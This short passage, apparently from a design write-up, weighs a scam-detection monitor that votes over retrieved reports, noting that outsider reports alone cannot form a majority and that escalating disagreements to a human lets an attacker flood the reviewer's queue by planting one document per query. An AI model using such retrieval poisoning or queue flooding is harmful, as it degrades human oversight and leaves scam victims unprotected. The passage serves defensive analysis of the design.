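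The drawback is that public reports alone can never form a majority. A scam that only outsiders have noticed would get one vote in five, and the monitor would call it safe until an employee approved two more reports of it. The operator could reduce the delay by sending a case to a person whenever the open passage disagrees with the approved ones, but an attacker could then fill that person's queue by planting one document per query.
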